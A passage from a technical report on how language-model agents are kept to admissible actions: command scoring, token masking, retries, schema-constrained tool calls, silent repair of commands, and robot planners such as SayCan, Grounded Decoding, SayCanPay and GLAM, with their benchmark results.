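A language model can also do the translating, but this takes more computation. The agent ReCAP splits a task into smaller and smaller subtasks until each one is a single action. Even when the last subtask was "pick up onion1 from board1", it called the model again to get the exact command, "Pick up onion1 from board1 using robot1". In *HaReCAP*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran ReCAP with Qwen3.5-27B and found that such calls made up 46% of all model calls in successful ALFWorld runs, and 24% to 30% in a cooking simulator. They replaced many of these calls with rules drawn from earlier successes, which cut token use by 15% to 20% on tasks that both versions solved. The system applies a rule only if it matches exactly one admissible action, and otherwise calls the model as before.

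### Scoring every allowed command

Scoring doesn't need the model to write anything. The software takes each allowed command in turn and computes how likely the model would have been to write it. If command a consists of tokens w_1 to w_n and x is the prompt, then

P(a | x) = p(w_1 | x) · p(w_2 | x, w_1) · … · p(w_n | x, w_1 … w_{n−1}).

If the model gives "heat" a probability of 0.5, "apple 1" after it 0.8, and "with microwave 1" after that 0.9, the whole command scores 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36. The agent takes the command with the highest score or samples one in proportion to the scores. SayCan, a 2022 robot system described in the next section, scores its skills this way. Longer commands tend to score lower because their scores are products of more probabilities, and this bias matters when an agent learns from its choices.

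Scoring every command with the language model takes more computation as the list grows. An ALFWorld list of about 30 commands is manageable, especially since the software can process the prompt once and reuse the result for each command. Scoring all 47,522 VirtualHome commands at each step would be far slower than comparing stored embeddings. Scoring also requires access to the model's token probabilities, which commercial services often restrict.

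*Dyad* (2026) uses a newer method that treats each action as a single choice, however many tokens its name has, instead of reading commands token by token. A separate network converts each action's description into numbers, and the system divides the probability among the actions permitted at that step.

Scoring always selects a command, even if every command on the list is bad. If the model gives two allowed commands probabilities of 0.0002 and 0.0001, rescaling them to add up to 1 turns them into 67% and 33%, which makes the first look like a fairly confident choice. A designer can add an option like "none of these" to the list, or check the total before rescaling and stop if it is very low.

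### Masking tokens while the model writes

With masking, also known as constrained decoding, the model writes the command itself, but software limits which tokens it can choose at each step. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) describes a checker that blocks every token that cannot lead to allowed text. The software adjusts the probabilities as it did for whole actions in the first section, and the model picks from the remaining tokens. If the only allowed commands are "open fridge" and "open microwave", the model has to start with "open" and can then choose "fridge" or "microwave".

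For a finite list, the checker can store the commands in a *prefix tree*, which branches wherever commands diverge. Tokens complicate this, because one token may cover several words or only part of one, and the checker has to consider a vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens at each step. *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets* (2026) measured 73 to 141 microseconds per mask for an existing tool and 0.65 microseconds for its own version of the prefix tree. Both times are short compared with the time a large model usually needs to produce a token, so masking is often the most efficient way to guarantee an allowed command from a long list.

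Masking can change which allowed command the model chooses. Suppose the model starts with "take" with probability 0.6 and "open" with probability 0.4. Only 5% of its continuations after "take" lead to an allowed command, perhaps because most name objects that aren't there, compared with 90% after "open".

Both "take" and "open" can begin an allowed command, so the mask blocks neither, and the model still picks "take" 60% of the time. The mask then limits it to the few allowed objects. Without the mask, the model would write an allowed "take" command with probability 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 and an allowed "open" command with probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. If we keep only the allowed commands, "take" makes up 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.36), or about 8%, and "open" about 92%.

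| Outcome | Free generation | Masking | Conditioning on an allowed command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed "take" command | 3% | 60% | 8% |
| Allowed "open" command | 36% | 40% | 92% |
| Command not allowed | 61% | 0% | 0% |

Masking can distort the model's probabilities because it works one token at a time. It blocks tokens that cannot lead to an allowed command, but does not account for how likely the model is to complete one. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives an extreme case in which a model writes strings of five binary digits, all equally likely. The rule is that a string starting with 0 must continue with zeros. That leaves 17 allowed strings, so each should have a probability of 1/17. Under masking, 00000 gets 1/2, because half of all strings start with 0 and the mask leaves only one way to finish.

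Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove a result that seems to contradict this, namely that masking never makes a correct answer less likely than in free generation, provided that the answer is allowed. For an allowed command a, they show that

P_masked(a) = P(a) / (Z_1 · Z_2 · … · Z_n),

where Z_i is the share of probability that the model gives to permitted tokens at position i. No Z can exceed 1, so P_masked(a) can't be smaller than P(a). The table agrees with this, since both kinds of allowed command become more likely. But the formula divides by Z, so a command gains most where the model's other continuations are worst. "Take" commands become 20 times as likely and "open" commands only 1.1 times. Masking is better than free generation if a disallowed command counts as a failure, and can still be much worse than conditioning.

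Exact conditioning is possible when the list of commands is short, because the software can score every command and rescale the scores. It is impractical when a grammar allows a huge number of texts, as *GrammarRL* (2026) explains, because the software would have to add up the probabilities of all of them. Some methods approximate it by drawing many samples, which takes more computation.

If no allowed command fits, the mask still forces the model to produce one. The output is well-formed, and a reader can't tell from it that the model would have written something else without the mask.

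### Rejecting a command and asking again

Rejection, which AutoHarness uses in the previous section, doesn't restrict what the model writes. If a checker finds that the command isn't allowed, the model tries again, usually with an error message in the prompt. *Try, Check and Retry* (2026) applies this method to software tools, and checks that the function exists, that the call has the required arguments and no unknown ones, and that each value has the right type.

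If every attempt is an independent draw from the same prompt, retrying until a command is allowed samples exactly from the model's distribution conditioned on the command being allowed. In the example above, the software would reject 61% of the commands, and the rest would split 8% to 92%. It would take 1/0.39, or about 2.6, attempts on average. If only 1% of the model's commands were allowed, it would take about 100. A model that always picks its most likely token would repeat the same rejected command indefinitely from an unchanged prompt, which is one reason to add an error message. The message changes the prompt, so the result no longer matches the original distribution, but it can also give the model the reason the command failed.

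This method handles cases where no command is suitable better than the others do, because the model can explain that it is stuck. It needs a limit on attempts and a rule for what happens once the limit is reached. In Stark and colleagues' robot, a poor match produces an error message and the model tries again. After repeated failures, the software tells the model that the robot can't perform the task, so that the model can explain this to the user.

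Leng, Thukral and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSense*, combine translation and retries to simulate daily routines in VirtualHome. They match actions and objects separately, requiring a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 for an action and 0.6 for an object. If a line misses either threshold, the language model rewrites it, and the software deletes it if it still fails after a fixed number of retries. Deleting a line is reasonable when the aim is to produce many hours of simulated activity, but it would be risky in a plan for a real task, since later steps may depend on the missing one.

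### Do fixed formats make models reason worse?

Recent experiments suggest that asking a model for a fixed format usually harms its reasoning more than enforcing the format with a mask does. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested ten models on mathematics, science, logic and writing tasks. Some prompts asked only for an answer, while others asked for a format such as JSON, a standard way to write structured data. For the six open-weight models, asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and enforcing it with a mask lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Most of the loss disappeared when a model could first reason freely and then convert its answer to the format.

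Three newer commercial models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, did almost as well or better when the prompt asked for a format. But a mask that forced GPT-5.4-nano to write XML lowered its mathematics score by 59 points, though the model did well with JSON.

Nguyen and colleagues kept the prompt and the requested format the same and changed only the mask. Across eleven open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, masking generally matched or improved accuracy. The most consistent gains came from masks that contained information about the answer. In one task, the model had to join the last letters of four names, and allowing only four-letter answers raised the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B from 60.7% to 66.1%. The comparison includes gains from making unreadable answers readable, which is fair for an agent because an unreadable command does nothing.

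The evidence on masking is mixed. In *The Constraint Tax* (2026), small models filled in calendar entries, and every entry was valid with or without a mask. But only 48.0% of entries were correct with the masked interface, 43.5 percentage points fewer than without it. Of the 104 errors with the masked interface, 102 were only a wrong duration. The test compared two complete interfaces, so the mask may not be the only cause, but the result shows that accuracy can fall sharply even when every entry is valid.

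*Capacity, Not Format* (2026) offers an explanation that fits most of these results. Its mathematics experiments suggest that making a model write structured output before it has finished reasoning causes the harm, and that models with spare capacity are unaffected. The practical solution for an agent would be to let the model reason in ordinary text and apply the mask only to the command. None of these studies tested agents in a simulated home, where the commands are short and the reasoning is different, so the size of the effect there is uncertain.

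### Tool calls that must match a schema

Masking has become a standard feature of commercial models through tool calls. A *tool call* is a request to run a function, such as one that books a flight, and a *schema* defines which arguments the function takes and the type of each. OpenAI's earlier JSON mode didn't guarantee that output would match a particular schema. In August 2024, OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* announced a setting that does. On OpenAI's test of complex schemas, GPT-4o with this setting complied 100% of the time, compared with less than 40% for a GPT-4 model from 2023. OpenAI had also trained the newer model on schemas, so the mask wasn't the only difference.

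Anthropic followed in November 2025 with a public beta for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Anthropic's 2026 *Strict tool use* documentation describes the same approach, in which a grammar restricts the tokens Claude can choose. AWS, Amazon's cloud service, also offers schema-constrained output for open-weight models.

A schema enforces what this report calls a vocabulary. It rules out unknown tools, missing arguments and text where a number belongs. It doesn't normally depend on the current state, so a request to cancel a flight that the user has already cancelled can still match the schema. A developer could change this by rewriting the schema before each step to list only the options available at that moment.

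How much a schema helps depends on how many format errors the model was making. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) limited Qwen2.5-7B to the names of the available tools, and its rate of choosing the right one rose from 49.5% to 78.1%. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), the Llama and Mistral models already wrote valid calls every time, and a schema changed their accuracy by 0.0 points. Mistakes of content remain even with a schema. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) tested Dream-Instruct, a model that doesn't write strictly from left to right, and found that a schema removed invented function names but not wrong argument values.

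Restricting a model to listed tools can also make it call one when it should call none. Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, tested this with 200 questions, each asked once with a suitable tool among ten options and once with ten unsuitable ones. The prompt told the model to answer "None" if nothing fitted, and the mask allowed that answer. Lee compared masked and free generation in six combinations of Qwen3 model size (0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters) and language (English and Korean). Masked models were clearly worse at declining in four combinations, by up to 29.5 points, and clearly better in none. When a suitable tool was available, they were better at choosing a tool in all six.

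Part of this comes from the length limit that accompanies the mask. In Korean, limiting the smallest model's answer to one line lowered its score by 20.0 points, and adding the mask raised it by 19.5. Most of the answers that the mask corrected had been unreadable without it. These are very small models, and larger ones may decline more reliably, but the result suggests that adding "None" to the list isn't always enough.

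Two restrictions can also conflict. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a working agent in which several models stopped using tools altogether. The developers had required the final answer to match a JSON schema, and the resulting mask blocked the tokens that begin a tool call.

### Silent repair

Some software corrects a bad command without calling the model again. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, found an example in their ALFWorld logs. The agent was holding an apple and had just arrived at the garbage can. The model wrote that it needed to move the apple there and gave the command "go to garbagecan 1.", including the full stop. The software sent "go to cabinet 1" to the environment instead.

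The model's command was inadmissible because ALFWorld doesn't offer a command to go where the agent already is. The software looked for an exact match among the 29 admissible actions, then for a command with the same beginning, and found neither. It then counted the words each action shared with the model's command. "Go to cabinet 1" shared "go" and "to", while "move apple 2 to garbagecan 1", which would have finished the task, shared "to" and "garbagecan". Both scored 2, and the software kept whichever came first in the list.

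The full stop prevented "1." from matching "1", but removing it wouldn't have helped, because both commands would then have scored 3. The agent went to the cabinet at step 6, returned to the garbage can at step 7 and put the apple in at step 8. If the software had rejected the command and the model had then corrected itself, the agent would have finished one step earlier.

*Memory-Driven Self-Improvement for Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2025) uses a cruder repair in ALFWorld. The software extracts an admissible action from Qwen2.5-7B's output. If the output contains none, as when the model wrote "You just picked up the desklamp 1", the software picks an action at random. Outside a simulation, a random action that the model never proposed could do damage.

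A log should therefore contain both the proposed and the executed action. The executed action explains what happened next. If the log kept only the model's text, going to the garbage can would appear to take the agent to a cabinet, and a system trained on such logs to predict the environment would learn something false. Liu and colleagues avoid this by training their predictor on executed actions.

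The proposed action shows what the model was trying to do. If the log held only the executed action, a reader could think the model had gone to a cabinet for no reason. The action failure rate would also appear to be zero, because every command that reached the environment was admissible, however often the software had intervened.

The difference also matters for statistics. Some methods estimate how well a new model would perform from the logs of an old one, by comparing how likely each model was to take the logged actions. With repair, the probability of executing action a is

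π(a | h) = Σ_u p(u | h) · Γ(a | h, u, A),

where h is the history, p(u | h) is the probability that the model writes text u, A is the set of admissible actions and Γ is the probability that the software turns u into a. The probability of "go to cabinet 1" therefore includes the probability of "go to garbagecan 1." and of every other text that the software would repair in the same way. No one can list all of these texts, so researchers use the model's probability of writing the executed command itself, which can be far off. If a repaired command broke something, an investigator would also need both entries to find out whether the model or the repair rule had chosen it.

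## How can an agent tell which action will succeed now?

A robot in a real kitchen has no list of admissible actions, and it can't try an action and then reset the kitchen. It may also drop an apple that is in plain view, which can't happen to an agent in a text game, so each action has some probability of success. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, estimated this probability partly with reinforcement learning and combined it with a language model's ratings of possible next actions. Many later robot planners build on their system, SayCan.

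The SayCan robot has a mobile base, one arm and a two-fingered gripper. Its language model only plans, by choosing among labelled skills, and can't see the kitchen. If someone asks for help with a spill, the model may suggest a vacuum cleaner even if there isn't one or the robot can't use it.

### Why a value function can measure feasibility

A *value function* estimates how much reward an agent can expect from its current state onwards. Ahn and colleagues used a reward of 1 when a skill succeeded and 0 otherwise. If the skill succeeds with probability p from state s, the expected reward is

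V(s) = 1 · p + 0 · (1 − p) = p.

The value function then estimates the probability of success from the camera image and the skill's label. "Pick up the apple" gets a high value when an apple is in view and a low one when the robot is crossing an empty room.

A skill's value equals its probability of success only if the agent doesn't discount later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.98, a skill that always succeeds after 20 movements has a value of 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67. The probability also depends on the controller, so a clumsy controller has a low value for picking up an apple that a better one could pick up easily.

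In the real robot, the link between value and probability was looser still. The learned values for picking up objects ran from about 0.2, when the skill was impossible, to about 0.5, when it had succeeded. Ahn and colleagues therefore rescaled them:

feasibility = (V − 0.2) / (0.5 − 0.2), limited to the range from 0 to 1.

A value of 0.35 counts as a 50% chance of success. The values came from a controller trained by reinforcement learning in simulation, but a second controller moved the arm. The second controller had learned by imitating human operators and succeeded more often.

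In the main experiments, only the picking skills used a learned value function. A rule based on distance scored the navigation skills. Putting an object down always scored 1, because the language model already put that step after a picking step, and "done" always scored 0.1. The kitchen results are therefore better evidence for using a feasibility score than for learning that score by reinforcement.

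### Usefulness times feasibility

To choose a skill, the robot needs the probability that running it will bring the task closer to completion. This probability has two parts:

P(progress) = P(success) · P(progress | success) + P(failure) · P(progress | failure).

Ahn and colleagues make two assumptions. A skill that fails makes no progress, so the second part is zero. A skill that succeeds makes progress with a probability equal to the one the language model gives its label as the next step. If i is the instruction and ℓ is the label, this leaves

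P(progress) = p(success | s, ℓ) · p(ℓ | i).

The first factor is feasibility and the second is usefulness. Assuming that a failed skill simply makes no progress is a simplification, because a failed grasp can make things worse by knocking the apple onto the floor. It is also a simplification to treat the probability that a model writes a label as the probability that the skill is useful. If someone asks for a soda and the kitchen has two equally good ones, fetching either would help, but the model has to divide its probability between them.

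The system selects skills in a loop:

1. The software puts the instruction in a prompt with 17 example plans.
2. The language model scores every skill's label as the next step, as described in the previous section.
3. The feasibility functions score every skill in the current state.
4. The software multiplies the two scores, and the robot performs the skill with the highest product.
5. The software adds that skill's label to the prompt and returns to step 2, until "done" has the highest product.

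Suppose a person asks for an apple that is on a counter in another part of the room.

| Skill | Usefulness | Feasibility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the apple | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Go to the counter | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |

The language model gives picking up the apple a higher score than going to the counter, but the robot goes to the counter. Once the apple is within reach, the feasibility of picking it up might rise to 0.9, and the product of that feasibility and the language model's score to at least 0.45.

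Unlike a mask, the product doesn't rule out any skill on the list. If the language model had given "pick up the apple" 0.95 and "go to the counter" 0.03, the products would be 0.095 and 0.027, and the robot would reach for an apple that wasn't there.

### What happened in the kitchen

Ahn and colleagues describe 551 skills, which cover 17 objects and include opening drawers and knocking things over. The main tests used only the more reliable skills, which were finding, picking up, carrying and putting down objects. Operators recorded 68,000 demonstrations with ten robots over 11 months for the imitation data alone.

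The team gave the robot 101 instructions, from "let go of the coke can" to requests that took ten or more steps. They tested it in an office kitchen and in a replica of that kitchen, where the robot had learned its skills. Three people judged whether the chosen skills were right for the instruction and whether the robot completed it, and two votes out of three counted as success.

| System | Correct plan | Task completed |
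|---|---|---|
| PaLM with feasibility, practice kitchen | 84% | 74% |
| PaLM with feasibility, real kitchen | 81% | 60% |
| FLAN with feasibility, practice kitchen | 70% | 61% |
| PaLM, usefulness only | 67% | not reported |
| PaLM, free text matched to the nearest skill | 74% | not reported |

Accounts of SayCan give different results because it was tested with two Google language models. Its results were 70% and 61% with FLAN, which has 137 billion parameters, and 84% and 74% with PaLM, which has 540 billion. Ahn and colleagues added PaLM in the second version of their paper.

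Ahn and colleagues state in their introduction that affordances nearly double performance over baselines without them. Their planning results show a smaller gain, from 67% to 84%, though this halves the share of wrong plans. They report only planning results for the version without the feasibility term, so the term's effect on completed tasks is unknown.

PaLM planned 17 more instructions correctly with feasibility than on usefulness alone. Nine of these were in two of the seven instruction groups, one made up of single-skill requests and one that varied the robot's starting situation. In the second group, for example, the robot might already be holding the can it had to put on the far counter. PaLM planned 2 of that group's 11 instructions correctly on usefulness alone and 7 with feasibility. Feasibility made no difference on requests that spelled out each step.

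Ahn and colleagues attribute 65% of the planning errors to the language model and 35% to the affordances. The language model often stopped too early in long tasks, for instance after bringing only one of two objects. It also had trouble with negation, as in a request for a snack that isn't an apple. Affordance errors account for most of the failures in the group with varied starting situations.

In a separate test with drawers, all the plans were correct, but the robot completed only 33% of the tasks, usually because it hadn't opened the drawer far enough or couldn't close it. The feasibility rule counted every drawer skill as possible whenever the robot was next to a drawer, so it could not predict these failures.

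### Beyond a fixed list of skills

SayCan can't choose a skill that isn't on its list, and scoring a long list is slow. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Grounded Decoding*, addressed both problems by applying the feasibility score to each token while the language model writes a command. The next token w_n is the one that maximises

p_LLM(w_n | w_1 … w_{n−1}, i) · p_G(w_1 … w_n | s).

The second factor, the *grounding function*, scores how well the command so far fits the scene, so it has to work on unfinished commands. "Pick up" should score well if the robot can pick up anything, and the score should depend on a particular object only once the command names one.

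The derivation assumes that the instruction and the state are independent, that they remain independent once the command is known, and that all commands are equally likely beforehand. The first assumption is doubtful in a kitchen, where people ask for a sponge because something has spilled. Without the third, the formula would also divide by the command's general probability, which would stop common phrases from being chosen just because they are common.

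On simulated tabletop tasks, Grounded Decoding was far cheaper than SayCan but no more successful:

| Method | Success | Tokens processed, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded Decoding, best token each time | 50% | 1 |
| Grounded Decoding, several candidate commands | 60% | 4.3 |
| SayCan | 64% | 113.7 |

Grounded Decoding had a clearer advantage over a language model with no grounding. In the hardest group of simulated mazes, it succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 54% for the ungrounded model. The grounding function there was the value function of a policy trained by reinforcement learning, as in SayCan.

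The team also tested the method on SayCan's kitchen robot. When an instruction didn't name the object, as in "bring me the fruit", the share of correct plans rose from 33% to 58%. But the language model used grounding only to reason about which objects were present, and SayCan's scoring then chose from the usual list. The gain may come from grounding, from reasoning first, or from both, and the test didn't cover commands outside the list.

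An open vocabulary doesn't give the robot new abilities, because the controller must still be able to carry out whatever the model writes. *What Language Does and What the Evidence Supports* (2026) counts Grounded Decoding among the systems that only arrange abilities the robot already has. By contrast, in BOSS, a system described in *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), the agent practises new chains of skills with guidance from a language model and adds them to its repertoire.

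### When the scene is unfamiliar

A learned feasibility score can be wrong in a scene unlike those it was trained on, and the product gives it just as much weight there. Hazra, Zuidberg Dos Martires and De Raedt (2023), in *SayCanPay*, tried to fit the score more closely to each environment. They replaced SayCan's value functions with a classifier trained on 400 to 800 expert plans from that environment. They also added a third factor, payoff, which estimates how close an action brings the agent to its goal:

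score = usefulness × feasibility × payoff.

In training, the last action of a successful plan has a payoff of 1, the one before it δ, the one before that δ², and so on, where δ is between 0 and 1. If an agent needs a ball and can pick up either the ball or a key, both actions are feasible, but picking up the ball has the higher payoff. To compare plans as well as single actions, the system keeps the three best partial plans, extends each with about six candidate actions, and keeps the best three again.

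The table shows how many of 100 plans found with this search reached the goal. The language models were Flan-T5 (11 billion parameters) and Vicuna (13 billion). "New" scenes had features such as unseen colours, extra objects or more rooms.

| Task and model | Scenes | Usefulness only | With feasibility | With payoff too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks into bowls, Flan-T5 | familiar | 98 | 98 | 98 |
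| Blocks into bowls, Flan-T5 | new | 96 | 22 | 24 |
| Picking up an object, Vicuna | familiar | 72 | 94 | 94 |
| Picking up an object, Vicuna | new | 9 | 12 | 10 |

SayCanPay's feasibility score helped or did no harm in familiar scenes, but in new block scenes it ruined plans that the language model would have got right by itself. The method therefore does not fully solve the problem of telling which action will succeed. The payoff score did more to shorten plans. When Hazra and colleagues added it with Vicuna, the share of block plans that succeeded and were as short as the expert's rose from 42% to 56%.

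The classifier's training examples may be part of the trouble. Those labelled "infeasible" are actions from other steps of the same plan or from other plans, and some of them may have been possible at the time. The classifier may therefore learn to predict which action an expert would take next rather than which actions are possible, and this probably transfers less well.

An agent can also stop relying on the score in unfamiliar situations. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes Text2Motion, a planner that rejects skills when the situation is too far outside their training data. Text2Motion also checks whether a sequence of skills is geometrically possible, so that an early step doesn't put an object where a later step can't reach it.

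### When a skill fails

SayCan adds each chosen skill to the prompt whether or not it worked. If the gripper misses the apple, the prompt still lists "pick up the apple" as a completed step. The value function may correctly give picking up the apple a high score, but the language model is now likely to rate "bring it to you" above repeating the step. That skill also scores well for feasibility, because the robot can drive to the person with an empty gripper. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that the system can't easily react when a skill fails despite a high value.

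Dasgupta, Kaeser-Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Collaborating with language models for embodied reasoning*, gave the planner feedback on what had happened. Their planner, the language model Chinchilla, writes instructions, and an actor trained by reinforcement learning carries them out in a small grid world. A reporter then describes the result in words, which the software adds to the planner's prompt.

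Each room contains four objects, and the actor can examine an object to reveal whether it is "good" or "bad". In one task, the planner must find the good object and pick it up. During one run, the planner instructed the actor to examine a red object, but the actor examined a pink one, and the reporter's output showed this. The planner went on to the other objects and later returned to the red one, which was the good object. If the system had recorded the original instruction as completed, it would have attributed the pink object's result to the red one.

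The planner must be able to use the reports. In a simpler task, the right object to pick up depended on what the actor found when it examined another object. Given all the information, the 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla named the right object 58% of the time, and the 70-billion-parameter version did so 96% of the time. Agents trained by reinforcement learning alone reached about 33% on this task after 140 million frames.

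In most of these tests, the reporter was a fixed program whose reports were always accurate. Dasgupta and colleagues also trained a reporter by reinforcement learning. It observed the grid world and chose between two messages, one saying that an object was close to a wall and the other that it was far from it. Its only reward came when the actor picked up the correct object at the end. It learned to report accurately because the planner interpreted the messages as ordinary English, so a false message led to the wrong object.

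This system has no feasibility term, so the planner can still propose an impossible action, and it gets feedback on the failure only afterwards. A later section examines how much such feedback reduces errors in general.

### What robot planners kept and dropped

Some planners of 2025 and 2026 kept SayCan's division between usefulness and feasibility but replaced the learned feasibility score with written rules. Byrd, Rivera and colleagues (2025) argue in *Constrained Natural Language Action Planning for Resilient Embodied Systems* that value functions guide a language model only loosely and can't guarantee a valid plan. In their system, SCLPlan, an engineer writes each action's preconditions and effects, as in the classical planning described earlier.

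SCLPlan uses these rules in two ways. When the language model proposes an action with an unmet precondition, the software blocks it and looks for steps that would make it possible, such as opening the fridge before taking the apple. The language model also translates the goal into logic, and at every step a classical planner tries to solve the rest of the task by itself.

| Test | Model | Language model only | With precondition check | Full SCLPlan |
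|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 134 tasks | GPT-4o-mini | 35% | 81% | 99% |
| ALFWorld, 134 tasks | GPT-4o | 62% | 97% | 99% |
| Harder simulated tasks, 16 | GPT-4o-mini | 6% | 69% | 63% |
| Harder simulated tasks, 16 | GPT-4o | 31% | 75% | 94% |

With the precondition check, about a quarter of the actions that the language models proposed in ALFWorld were invalid. The software made 53% of these possible for GPT-4o-mini and 70% for GPT-4o. In the full system, the classical planner produced about four-fifths of the actions in ALFWorld, so the system's 99% success rate there is weak evidence of the language model's ability. On the harder tasks, such as "cook an egg" without a "cook" command, the classical planner almost never found a complete solution, and most of the benefit came from the precondition check.

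Byrd and colleagues also ran SCLPlan on Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm. SCLPlan completed all ten tasks, while the language model alone completed five and the classical planner alone completed three. The version with only the precondition check completed seven, but failed three that the language model alone had completed. With so few runs, chance may account for some of these differences.

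Rules and value functions assess different kinds of feasibility. A rule can require an empty gripper before the robot picks up an apple. It doesn't estimate how often the gripper will slip, but a value function can if the scene resembles its training data.

*Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) uses similar rules to mask tokens while the language model writes. The model ranks what remains, and a search looks ahead for choices that seem good now but cause problems later. *Embodied Neuro-symbolic AI* (2026) proposes a design for factory robots in which a language model may write the plan as a program, but software must check it against safety constraints before the robot moves.

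Other robot planners use a *vision-language-action model* instead of the fixed list and the separate feasibility score. The model takes in camera images and an instruction and produces the robot's movements. In *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, Timothy B. Lee (2026) compares the arrival of one such model, Google's RT-2, in July 2023 to the arrival of GPT-3 in language. Google DeepMind released a newer one, Gemini Robotics 2.5, in November 2026.

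Many of these systems still divide the work as SayCan did. In Hi Robot and π0.5, a high-level model uses images of the scene to write the next subtask in ordinary language, and a low-level model turns it into movement. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) describes this as a continuation of SayCan's affordance principle, but the connection is loose. The high-level model has visual input, which SayCan's language model lacked, but no separate function estimates whether the low-level model will succeed.

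A subtask written in free text can also be ambiguous, or require a movement that the low-level model never learned. The planner in *Dream What I Can* (2026) instead produces a few images of how the scene should look at later stages, and the low-level policy tries to reach them. *τ0-VLA* (2026) keeps subtasks in words but has the planner do extra computation before choosing one, guided by a model that predicts how the world will change.

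Newer systems monitor for failure more closely than SayCan did. The high-level model in π0.5 can detect a failed subtask and replan. *Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control* (2026) describes a planner that updates its record of progress about twice a second. Google's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) includes a reasoning model that judges from images whether a task has succeeded, and it did this better than GPT-5. Monitoring lets a robot try again after it misses an apple, but when a failed attempt would break something, the robot still needs to estimate its chance of success beforehand.

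## What does reinforcement learning teach an agent that chooses from a list?

In SayCan, reinforcement learning trained the feasibility scores but not the language model, so a model that rated useless steps highly would keep doing so. The alternative is to train the language model itself as the policy, so that it changes with experience. *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning* (Carta, Romac and colleagues, 2023) did this with a method called GLAM.

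### Six commands in a grid world

GLAM's agent moves around BabyAI-Text, a grid world that describes the agent's surroundings in words. The agent has six commands: turn left, turn right, go forward, pick up, drop and toggle. Its tasks include going to an object, putting one object next to another, and finding the right key for a locked door. Each room also contains eight objects irrelevant to the task.

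Every step works in the same way:

1. The software puts the six commands, the goal, the last three observations and the last two actions into a prompt.
2. The language model, a version of Flan-T5 with 780 million parameters, scores each command in the same way as SayCan's model.
3. The software divides each score by the sum of all six, which gives the policy π(a | x) = P(a | x) / Σ_b P(b | x).
4. The agent draws one command from these probabilities and carries it out.

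The agent can only choose commands from the list, and the list is the same in every state. It includes "pick up" even when there is nothing to pick up, so the agent has to learn from rewards when that command is useful.

GLAM updates the language model with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. After the agent has played for a while, PPO makes an action more likely if it led to more reward than expected, and less likely if it led to less. The expected reward comes from the value function, a small network attached to the language model. The actual reward minus the expected reward is called the *advantage*, A.

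PPO also limits how far the policy can move in one round of learning. If ρ is the new probability of an action divided by its old probability, PPO maximises the average of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ),

where "clip" keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, there is nothing more to gain from a good action once its probability has risen by 20%. Without this limit, a few lucky outcomes could change the model drastically.

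### What carried over to new tasks

Carta and colleagues trained the agent on a mixture of tasks for up to 1.5 million steps. It succeeded 80% of the time after 250,000 steps and 90% after about 600,000. DRRN, the text-game agent described earlier, and a version of Flan-T5 without pretraining were both still below 20% at the end. A PPO agent that received symbols instead of text had almost reached 40%.

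Most of the speed therefore came from what the model had already learned from text. In a simpler task, Carta and colleagues also varied the length of the list from three commands to nine, only three of which were useful. Longer lists slowed the other agents but did not affect GLAM, perhaps because a pretrained model quickly discards commands such as "sleep". A short list may help a language model less than it helps an agent trained from scratch.

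The trained agent coped well with new objects. Unfamiliar nouns had no effect, and invented names such as "faze dax" lowered its success rate by 13%. Other changes did far more damage:

| Change after training | Trained model | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| New task: pick up one object, then another | 12% | 7% before training, 5% with random commands |
| Synonyms for the commands, such as "move ahead" | 12% | 1% before training |
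| Everything in French, simplest task only | 2% | 30% with random commands |

The agent had learned to use particular command names, and replacing them with synonyms reduced its success by 87%. A designer who renames the commands after training will probably have to retrain the agent.

Carta and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning with *behavioural cloning*, in which a model learns to imitate recorded actions. On the task of going to an object, GLAM reached a success rate of 82% after 400,000 steps, compared with 73% for a model that imitated 400,000 steps of a program that always succeeds. With invented object names, the rates were 74% and 63%. GLAM's advantage is moderate at best, because the margins of error for behavioural cloning were about 7 or 8 percentage points.

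Imitating an expert probably falls short partly because an expert who never takes a wrong turn provides no examples of how to recover from one. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* addresses this by letting the student model start a task and having a stronger model take over partway through. On HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, reinforcement learning cost roughly four to six times as much as imitating these short continuations to reach the same accuracy. Imitation can therefore compete with reinforcement learning if the examples start from the student's own mistakes.

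### Why longer commands get lower scores

GLAM's commands are all about the same length, but in ALFWorld an agent may have to choose between "look" and "take apple 1 from countertop 1". As noted earlier, scoring tends to favour the shorter one. Suppose the model gives "look" a probability of 0.3 and each of the six words in the longer command a probability of 0.7:

| Command | Raw score | Share | Score per word | Share |
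|---|---|---|---|---|
| look | 0.3 | 72% | 0.3 | 30% |
| take apple 1 from countertop 1 | 0.7⁶ = 0.118 | 28% | 0.7 | 70% |

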